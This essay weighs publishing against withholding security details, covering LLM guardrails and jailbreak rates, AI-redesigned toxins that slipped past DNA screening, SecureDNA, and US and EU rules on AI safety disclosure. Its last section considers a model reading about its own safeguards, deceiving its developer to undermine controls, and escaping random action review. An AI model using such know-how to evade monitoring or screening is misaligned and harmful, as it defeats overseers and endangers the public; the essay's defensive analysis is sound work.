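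The guardrail decides and explains in a single step, so asking for an explanation may also have changed some of its decisions. Attack success rose from 1.2 to 2.7 per cent even in a separate test where the attacker could not read the messages. Each training method had only one run. The attacker never saw FORK's written rules, so the experiment did not test what would happen if they leaked.

### When a better defence deters attack

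In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when it is worthwhile for a developer to keep finding and repairing weaknesses like these. They first show that the developer needs far fewer tests when each repair blocks more than one attack. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks work and each test hits one of them at random. If every repair blocks only the jailbreak that prompted it, the developer needs about 7,500 tests on average to block them all. If the jailbreaks fall into ten equal families and one repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 29. Both figures apply only if every repair works and no later update undoes it. If new features keep adding possible attacks, the developer may eventually block each one and still always have some left to fix.

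In the second part of the paper, the developer commits to a level of defence and the attacker sees it before deciding how hard to try, as in the airport games. The developer finds and fixes weaknesses at rate *m* before anyone exploits them, and repairs the system at rate *μ* after a successful attack. An attacker who puts in effort *a* finds a weakness at rate *ra*. He gains *v* for each unit of time that it stays open and pays *c* for each unit of effort, so his expected profit is

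(*v* / *μ*) · *ra* / (*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

The fraction *ra* / (*ra* + *m*) is his chance of finding the weakness before the developer does, and 1 / *μ* is how long he can then use it on average. His first unit of effort is worth the most. If even that doesn't pay, he stays away, which happens when

*m* · *μ* ≥ *vr* / *c*.

The developer can therefore deter the attacker by finding weaknesses sooner, repairing them faster or both. In the paper's numerical example, *v* is 4 and the other quantities are all 1, so the product has to reach 4. With no extra investment, the product is 1 and the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates would raise it to 4 and deter him.

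Deterrence may still increase the developer's total loss. Suppose the developer loses 8 for each unit of time an attacker has access, 1.5 for each unit increase in *m*, and 2 for each unit increase in *μ*.

| Choice | *m* | *μ* | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra defence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheapest overall | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

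The developer does best by spending mostly on faster repair and accepting that one attack in three will succeed. If each breach caused a larger loss, deterrence would be the best choice. Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. The model suits harms that stop when the developer repairs the system, but faster repair does little good if the attacker needs only one answer, such as the recipe for a poison.

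They don't consider publication, but their formula leads to much the same test as Anderson's model of source code. If repair speed stays the same, publishing a design helps when it lets friendly testers raise *m* by a larger factor than attackers can raise *r*. An unknown defence deters nobody, so a developer that hides its design still has reason to publicise how quickly it finds and repairs jailbreaks.

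### Whether delay is worth having

Many security researchers would apply Kerckhoffs's principle here and say that a safeguard that fails once people know how it works was never sound.

Others reply that most real attackers know less and try less hard than these testers, so a defence that only slows them down is still useful. FORK's experiments show how much the attacker's skill matters. Without a guardrail, fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded against two leading models at most 0.2 per cent of the time. An attacker who adapted, and who could also alter the user's messages, succeeded 66 and 74 per cent of the time. Someone who copies old attacks from a website is closer to the fixed test than to the adaptive attacker.

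In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that a defender should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, rather than to stop every attack. They measured the computing power needed to jailbreak ten small models. Some attacks need the model's weights, so a developer can make them harder by keeping the weights private. When the researchers developed such an attack on one model and tried it on another whose weights they treated as secret, it succeeded only 15 per cent of the time.

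However, their measurements also show that some delays offer little protection. Even the attacks that used the weights took at most about three minutes per question on a single graphics card. Moving from the smallest to the largest model in one family increased the computation these attacks needed 20-fold. Ready-made jailbreaks needed less computation to begin with, and the same move increased it less than threefold, so an attacker will naturally use them instead. Constitutional Classifiers delayed attackers far longer, since even the original pair took testers 27 hours on average to beat with a universal jailbreak.

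If the person who finds a jailbreak posts it online, a delay of 27 hours protects the developer only until that first success, because people with no skill can then use it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for the new jailbreak and retrain its filters, but a company that has released the weights can't. Attackers who can adapt are also becoming more common, because an AI system can now do the adapting for them, as in the experiment by Deep and colleagues.

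A developer should test a safeguard against people who have its full description, and should not release one that fails badly. The developer can still withhold details that outside testers don't need, such as how suspicious a message has to be before a filter blocks it. Nobody knows how long withholding such details delays attackers. A developer could find out by giving the full design to a random half of its paid testers and comparing how long each half takes to find a universal jailbreak.

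## DNA synthesis screening: sharing a weakness with vetted users only

Companies that make DNA to order also avoid revealing how suspicious an order must be before they stop it. A biologist who wants to study a protein sends such a company a DNA sequence, the string of chemical letters from which a cell can build the protein, and receives the DNA within days. The same service could supply part of a toxin or a virus, so many of the largest companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that a close match leads to further review, not automatic refusal. The company considers whether the customer's institution is genuine and the research purpose plausible, because vaccine developers, for example, may have good reason to order DNA from a dangerous virus.

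Anyone can find out roughly how companies screen orders. The sensitive parts are the list of sequences and the matching rule. Governments publish lists of controlled toxins and microbes, but Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* points out that these are not organised by sequence, so the industry has had to compile its own database. The full database could draw an attacker's attention to a hazard he had not thought of. The matching rule would show him how much he had to change a sequence before the software stopped recognising it.

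An attacker whom one company turns down can try another, so more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, many of them competitors, share screening practices through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. This is the Information Sharing situation in Swire's model.

### What the Microsoft study found

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biological security. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign a well-known toxin. A protein is a chain of building blocks that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The tools generated different chains that should fold into much the same shape. Screening software checks for similarity to known chains, so it could miss these redesigns. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated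 DNA Technologies, ran thousands of them through their software, which failed to catch them.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported a larger version of this test. It covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said the team made between a few hundred and a couple of thousand versions of each, roughly 70,000 altogether. According to slides by Twist Bioscience, four makers of screening software took part.

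Before the repair, results varied widely between tools, and some flagged barely any of the designs that looked most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the repair, the tools caught 97 per cent of such designs on average. An average can hide a weak tool, which matters because an attacker can choose his supplier. If three tools caught 99 per cent and the fourth 91, the average would still be 97.

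To judge which designs were likely to work, the team used a computer to predict each one's shape, then scored how close the shape was to the original and how confident the prediction was. But a protein with the right shape may still do nothing. Some of the designs that escaped detection were probably harmless, and some that the team left out of the 97 per cent figure because they scored badly might have worked. The study therefore measured how well the screening software recognised certain designs, and provides little evidence of how many working toxins an attacker could have obtained.

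A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, gave some reassurance. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition while keeping it working. The paper also reports a harder test of the repaired screening software, in which each piece of an order contained less information. Two of the four screening tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous designs and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

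Wittmann and colleagues still expect this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve, because it depends on resemblance to something already known. They want software that predicts what a sequence does, but say none is ready for use. A specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre on the day the *Science* paper appeared also said that the hard part will be predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist.

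### Who learned about the weakness, and when

The team borrowed its procedure from coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

| Date | Who learned of the weakness | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | DNA suppliers, US officials and a few trusted contacts | The first results, on one toxin |
| Next ten months or so | Makers of screening software and other partners | Designs to test and repair their tools against |
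| July 2024 | Members of the industry consortium | An account of the weakness and directions to the repaired software |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint (a paper released before peer review) with much of the data left out |
| October 2025 | The public | The *Science* paper, with more data, and a way to apply for the rest |

The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz at the 2023 workshop not to distribute the first paper. It also reports that four companies took part in the first test, whereas Microsoft's accounts mention two.

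Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a fix for the original toxin within one or two weeks. The team wrote its first paper within a month and extended it within two months. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

Nobody set a disclosure deadline of the kind usual for software, and one was less necessary because the toolmakers helped run the study and fixed their products quickly. Secrecy was easy to justify in the first months. It is harder to see what the public gained by not learning of the weakness until December, when the consortium's members had had the fix since July 2024. Suppliers outside the consortium may have had no earlier warning.

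The details were riskier to publish because the new software still missed some designs, and a full set of results would show an attacker which ones. If the new software had caught them all, a list of designs that the old software missed would have been of limited use to him.

### How IBBIS decides who sees the data

Experts disagreed about what to publish. Some wanted everything released to help people build better defences, while others thought the possible harm so great that nobody should share such information at all. The authors first withheld the most sensitive material, but the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of it. They compromised on managed access, in which the paper is public and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code.

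Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and one of the paper's authors, said that the team asked of each item how much easier it would make an attacker's work, given what he could already get elsewhere. This let them publish more than they had in the preprint. They sorted what remained into three tiers:

- the redesigned sequences
- the sequences together with whether the screening software caught each one
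- the computer code that produced and tested them

Applicants must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that a committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. Alexanian described the rules as meant to exclude a few people rather than admit only a few. Applicants at a recognisable institution should have little trouble, and those without one can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply.

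The scheme also provides for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the scheme running indefinitely. Wittmann and colleagues used the same arrangement for the data from their 2026 study.

### Checking an order without reading it

IBBIS has to trust the people it admits, because they could pass on the data once they have read it. SecureDNA, a screening system that a group of biologists and cryptographers launched in 2022, tries to avoid the need for such trust. SecureDNA says it discloses neither customers' orders nor hazards that are not yet public. Keeping orders private also matters to suppliers, since customers such as drug companies may not want an outside screening service to read their designs.

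The system cuts an order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number, *h*. The supplier's computer disguises the number by raising it to a random power, *r*, and sends the result to a group of independently run servers. Between them they raise it to a second secret power, *k*, of which each server holds only a share. The supplier then removes its own disguise:

((*h*ʳ)ᵏ)^(1/*r*) = *h*ᵏ

SecureDNA has already raised every entry on its hazard list to the same power *k*. If a scrambled piece of the order matches a scrambled entry, the system flags the order. The servers that hold *k* never receive *h*, and the supplier sees neither *k* nor the list.

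An example with small numbers shows that the two routes give the same answer. Suppose that *h* is 3, *r* is 4 and *k* is 5, and that everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The supplier raises 3 to the power 4, gets 12 and sends it to the servers, which raise 12 to the power 5 and return 18. The supplier then raises 18 to the power 3, which for these numbers undoes the power 4, and gets 13. SecureDNA's list also contains 13, which is 3 raised directly to the power 5. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to find the secret powers.

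SecureDNA's second secret is which pieces of each hazard it protects. It chooses them at random from the hazard's important parts, and also protects variants that computer models predict would still work. An attacker who does not know the choice would have to change the whole sequence, which makes it more likely to stop working. Suppose a hazard has 50 possible pieces and the system protects five of them. An attacker who knew which five could change only those. One who did not know, and changed 25 at random, would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including all five.

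This comes close to what Kerckhoffs wanted from a cipher. SecureDNA can explain its method openly because the protection depends on the power *k* and the random choice of pieces, both of which it could replace after a leak. But it can't hide the answer to a query, so someone who could submit unlimited guesses would slowly learn what is on the list. The operator therefore has to control who may submit queries and how often.

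The cryptography also serves a different purpose from IBBIS's committee. It lets a supplier check whether an order matches the list without anyone seeing the list, but a researcher who wants to know why a screening tool missed a design has to see the design.

### Outside critics and determined attackers

Vetting shuts out some of the people most likely to find faults. An independent researcher has to justify himself to a committee, and even an approved critic can't freely publish the evidence for what he finds. IBBIS also has a conflict of interest, even if the committee is entirely fair, because it controls access to data that others need to check a paper co-written by its own technical lead.

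Sharing a weakness only with vetted users may sacrifice less outside help in DNA synthesis screening than it would in ordinary software. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Park and Park's argument for openness depends on having many outsiders willing to help, and this field has few. But excluding any specialist also matters more when there are so few.

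Independent tests can replace some of the missing scrutiny. The US standards agency NIST began monthly tests of screening in August 2025, working with IBBIS, SecureDNA and the research organisation MITRE. If an outside body publishes scores but keeps its test sequences private, customers can learn that a tool is weak without learning what it misses, an option that buyers of TETRA radios did not have.

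Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the industry consortium, wanted the Microsoft study repeated every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when it was published. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi (2026), in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, describe plans for a permanent group to handle such findings. They note that a flaw in one screening tool is often present in all the others. That strengthens the case for warning every toolmaker before the public.

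A determined group could also repeat the Microsoft work, since the design tools are freely available. Jacob Beal, who builds screening software at RTX BBN Technologies and worked on the study, saw little point in keeping the findings from people who could reproduce them within a few hours, but also no reason to help everyone else. Managed access therefore mainly slows down less capable attackers.

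It may do more than that for the second tier. A capable group could make its own redesigns, but to learn which ones pass, it would have to get the screening software or place real orders, which might expose the group. This protection lasts only while toolmakers are careful about who gets their software.

Withholding one study's data also doesn't restrict access to the design tools themselves. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access for these too, based on each tool's risk. It also recommends that developers balance security against fair access, since a strict rule about affiliation could exclude legitimate scientists at little-known institutions.

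### Suppliers that do not screen

This secrecy is of little value if an attacker can buy from a company that never checks. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) reports that few suppliers have adopted both kinds of screening and that cost is a major barrier. It cites an estimate that checking the customer costs £0.95 an order. Even this small cost means that a company that skips the check can undercut one that does not.

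In a test published in May 2024, researchers ordered DNA from which a skilled laboratory could have reconstructed a dangerous virus, although it was not identical to any regulated pathogen's DNA. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply it, including 12 members of the industry consortium. The consortium called the test misleading. Its members knew that the orders were linked to prominent laboratories at MIT, and it said that they had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. If so, the test shows how much depends on the customer check when the sequence check is inconclusive, but not whether an unknown customer could have bought the same DNA.

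Governments have moved slowly. By April 2026 Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union had all put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026). In *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, Peresson (2025) lists British guidance from 2024 and a New Zealand bill from 2025 among these measures, and warns that weak enforcement leaves gaps and puts responsible companies at a disadvantage. A 2024 American policy would have made screening a condition of federal research money, so it would have bound only people spending that money. Diggans said in October 2025 that the government was rewriting the policy, and the condition had apparently still not taken effect by June 2026.

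Supporters of compulsory screening also want suppliers to keep records of their orders. According to a statement reposted by HEAL Security, investigators could then trace a threat that the software missed, and knowing about the records would itself deter misuse. Suppliers therefore have good reason to publicise the record-keeping, as with hidden car trackers, while keeping the matching rule private.

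Laboratories can also make DNA on a benchtop machine, so no supplier sees the order. Diggans says in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that American policy encourages the makers of such machines to check their customers. A machine that screened its own orders would need the hazard list, and its owner could take the machine apart at leisure, as Midnight Blue did with a police radio. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography like SecureDNA's could let a central service screen these orders securely, even for machines kept off the internet.

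## AI developers' safety documents: public text, redactions and confidential audits

DNA suppliers mostly decide for themselves how much to reveal about their screening, but the largest AI developers have less choice. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what these companies must publish about their defences, and the European Union has a voluntary code. The three laws and the code all let companies keep some details secret.

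The rules cover both refusal training and filters, which stop people misusing a model, and locks, passwords and network controls, which stop people stealing its weights. Keeping the location of the weights secret is worth more than keeping the workings of a filter secret, because a company can retrain a filter that fails but can't get stolen weights back.

### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. If a developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. A catastrophe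 is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only an account of how the developer "approaches" it. A general statement of good intentions might therefore satisfy California but not New York. The act also lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services consider further publication requirements, so the state could require more disclosure without passing another law.

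The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses California's wording for the framework, but adds an annual independent audit.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but it gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Before releasing a model in Europe, a company that has signed the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The report lists every safety measure with its limitations, every security measure, and all the test results that bear on serious risks. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the company to show only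 flattering ones. The company publishes a summary only so far as this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

An American developer starts with a public document and redacts parts of it, while a European report starts out confidential and the company publishes part of it.

| Rules | What the public sees | Who sees more | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each model | State emergency office, which receives summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | January 2026 |
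| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | Office in the Department of Financial Services, which receives similar summaries | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Independent auditor, who reads the unredacted documents | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU code | Summaries, where needed | AI Office, which receives the full report on each model | August 2025 |

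The EU date is when the AI Act's rules for these models began to apply. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) adds that the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

### What a developer may cut

The three American laws have the same rule on redactions. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what sort of information it removed and why, unless the description itself would reveal too much, and it must keep the full text for five years.

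How much a company should redact depends on the defence. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte (a million megabytes), and the company lets no more than one megabyte a second leave the computers that hold them. A thief who breaks in over the network then needs more than 11 days to copy the weights, whether or not he has read about the limit. Publishing the idea does the company little harm, and a friendly reader might point out that the limit doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a disk. The company should keep secret which machines hold the weights and how much traffic sets off an alarm, because a thief who knew the alarm's threshold could stay just below it. The British government recommended much the same division for source code.

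Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers made a similar division before any of these laws existed. It explained why it omitted some material, but not how much.

Swire's distinction between security and competition also matters here. A firm that wants to hide its methods from rivals doesn't need to call them security secrets, because trade secrets are a separate permitted reason for redaction. But an outsider who sees a redaction marked "cybersecurity" still can't tell whether the missing text describes a defence or admits that the firm lacks one.

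The laws offer some protection against that second possibility. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. TETRA's TEA1 looked stronger than it was, and this rule addresses that problem more directly than a duty to publish does. A company can redact how strong a defence is, but it takes a legal risk if it overstates that strength.

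Employees can help expose improper redactions. California and Illinois bar developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for telling the state's attorney general that they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law. New York has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A developer that publishes a redacted document could also publish a hash of the full one, as Anthropic does for the software flaws it finds, though none of the three laws requires this. An investigator who asked for the full text four years later could then use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it, instead of having to take the company's word, as now.

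The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for later violations. A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could afford these fines, so the laws depend heavily on companies caring about their reputations.

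### RAND's security levels for model weights

A company can also say how well it protects its weights by referring to a public standard. RAND, an American research organisation, published one in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand. The European Commission's code cites the report as guidance that developers can compare themselves with.

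| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations by the same states |

RAND also described measures suited to each level, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. These are all matters of design, so a spy who reads the report learns that a well-defended company keeps few copies, but not which building they are in or who has access. Most of the measures would obstruct him just as much if he knew about them. Publication also helps every developer that has yet to secure its weights, so the standard belongs in Swire's Open Source box.

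It is less clear that a company should announce which level it has reached. A claim to be at level 3 may deter criminals, but a foreign intelligence agency can infer from it that the company did not build its defences to stop agencies. The agency had probably assumed that already. A company at level 1 has much more to lose by announcing its level, but it is also the company the public most needs to know about. The EU code deals with this problem by having the developer tell the AI Office which attackers it means to stop, what measures it has taken and how those measures would stop them. The code also contains a public list of standard security measures. A developer that departs from the list has to justify its substitute, but attackers cannot read these exceptions.

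Companies have a good case for hiding the layout of their defences. Like Masséna, someone trying to steal model weights can't practise on a copy of the defences, and the company may catch them on their first attempt. Secrecy works much less well against insiders, who can learn the layout by doing their jobs. RAND's third security level already requires a company to withstand insiders, so its security can't depend on staff not knowing where things are.

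The code exempts a model from the security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker model.

### Letting an auditor read the full text

An outsider can't check a company's claim to have reached level 3 without seeing the details it has withheld. The company can show those details in confidence to an auditor, who then tells the public whether the claim is true.

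Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to hire an independent auditor each year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, and to whatever else the audit reasonably requires. The developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the developer's premises, take no copies and make few or no notes.

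The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so even they depend largely on the auditor's judgement.

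The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the rules on the framework, the model reports and redactions. An auditor should therefore be able to object if a company calls something a security secret merely because it is embarrassing. But the law does not list redactions among the things the audit report must discuss.

A compliance audit also doesn't establish that a defence works. If a company writes that it filters dangerous requests, an auditor may confirm only that it runs a filter. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 existing defences, and most failed more than nine times in ten. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, so relying on audits alone may reward companies for promising little.

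An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to undergo an annual audit and give their unredacted safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version contains neither requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the changes to a wish to align the law with California's.

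Seven weeks later, the senator who had introduced the final version proposed restoring outside checks. His bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May, would have an outside verifier report on two of the weak points in the Illinois audit: whether each redaction was justified and where the framework was too vague to check. The attorney general could read the full report on request. From 2029, developers would have to choose a state-accredited verifier. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine still described New York as having no audit requirement.

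The EU code provides for outside testing as well as review by officials. Companies that sign it give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure may publish their findings. The company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), roughly half the usual deadline for disclosing a software flaw. It can delay longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

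In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. An evaluator who is there every week can see whether staff follow the rules when a release is late, which an annual visitor may never find out. However, a company can withdraw a pledge more easily than it can avoid obeying a law. The arrangement will also be much less useful to the public if evaluators need the company's permission to publish unfavourable findings.

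Each additional reader of a document may leak it. If ten people see a document and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The EU's arrangement adds another risk. The AI Office holds descriptions of many companies' defences in one place, so a spy who got into its files would not need to break into each company. Illinois avoids this by leaving the documents with the companies, but its officials then have less evidence of their own if they doubt an auditor.

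Confidential review also fails if the reviewers hide the fact that a defence is weak, as ETSI's experts did with TEA1. An auditor has to be free to tell the public about a weakness, even if he can't say where it is. Illinois partly provides for this by requiring publication of the findings, though the company writes the summary and makes the redactions. New York's bill would have the verifier write and publish the summary instead.

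### When the reader is an AI system

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text. Unlike a codebook or fortress plan, a published description of a safeguard may therefore end up in the training data of the model it is meant to restrain.

The new laws make this more likely. Large developers must publish a framework on their websites that covers the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight during internal use. In all three states, a developer must also report a critical safety incident if a model deceives the company to undermine its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This reporting requirement excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

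A model that had read about its own safeguards would be a planning adversary only if it also had an aim that they obstructed and could use what it had read. People disagree about how likely that is. A model may also be unable to accurately recall a document it was trained on. But later models may be trained on these documents too, and developers are writing them years before they know what those models will be like.

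The argument for keeping details out of training data is that a developer chooses what its model trains on. Wellington couldn't stop Napoleon reading the London newspapers, but an AI company can leave a document on the web for people and remove it from its own training data. Authors can help by including an agreed string of characters that developers search for when filtering data. Removing a document before training is also far easier than making a model forget it afterwards.

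The strongest case for withholding material concerns the exact contents of tests. A model that has seen the questions and expected answers may pass without having the quality the test is meant to measure. The company then learns nothing from the result, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. The European Commission's code gives an example of a safety measure with a similar drawback, in which training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

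Filtering marked documents out of training data works badly for general ideas, because journalists and bloggers repeat them in their own words without the agreed string. Another company may ignore the string, and a model that can search the web may find the original document while it is working. A developer is now unlikely to keep its models from learning that developers monitor models, but it may still be able to keep a particular threshold or set of test questions from them.

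Many researchers would resist going further and withholding safety work from the public. The field would lose some independent critics, as DNA screening may have, and companies couldn't repeat or improve on each other's results. Researchers also use AI models as assistants, and a model that knew nothing about safeguards would be less help in designing better ones.

Secrecy also faces a Kerckhoffs-style objection. A capable model might work out a lot about its safeguards from its instructions and from what happens when a guardrail blocks an action. If a safeguard works only while the model doesn't know about it, the developer may not notice when it stops working.

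Some safeguards avoid the problem in the same way as the Los Angeles airport patrols. Suppose a company announces that its staff review a random 5 per cent of a model's actions, but keeps each day's selection secret. If the model did something forbidden 100 times, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that staff would review at least one of those actions, even if the model knew the odds. The reviewers would still have to recognise the action as forbidden. A model that did only one forbidden thing would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping review, so a company can't rely on random checks where a single action could do irreparable harm. In those cases, the company has to check every action before the action takes effect, using a method that it expects the model to have read about.
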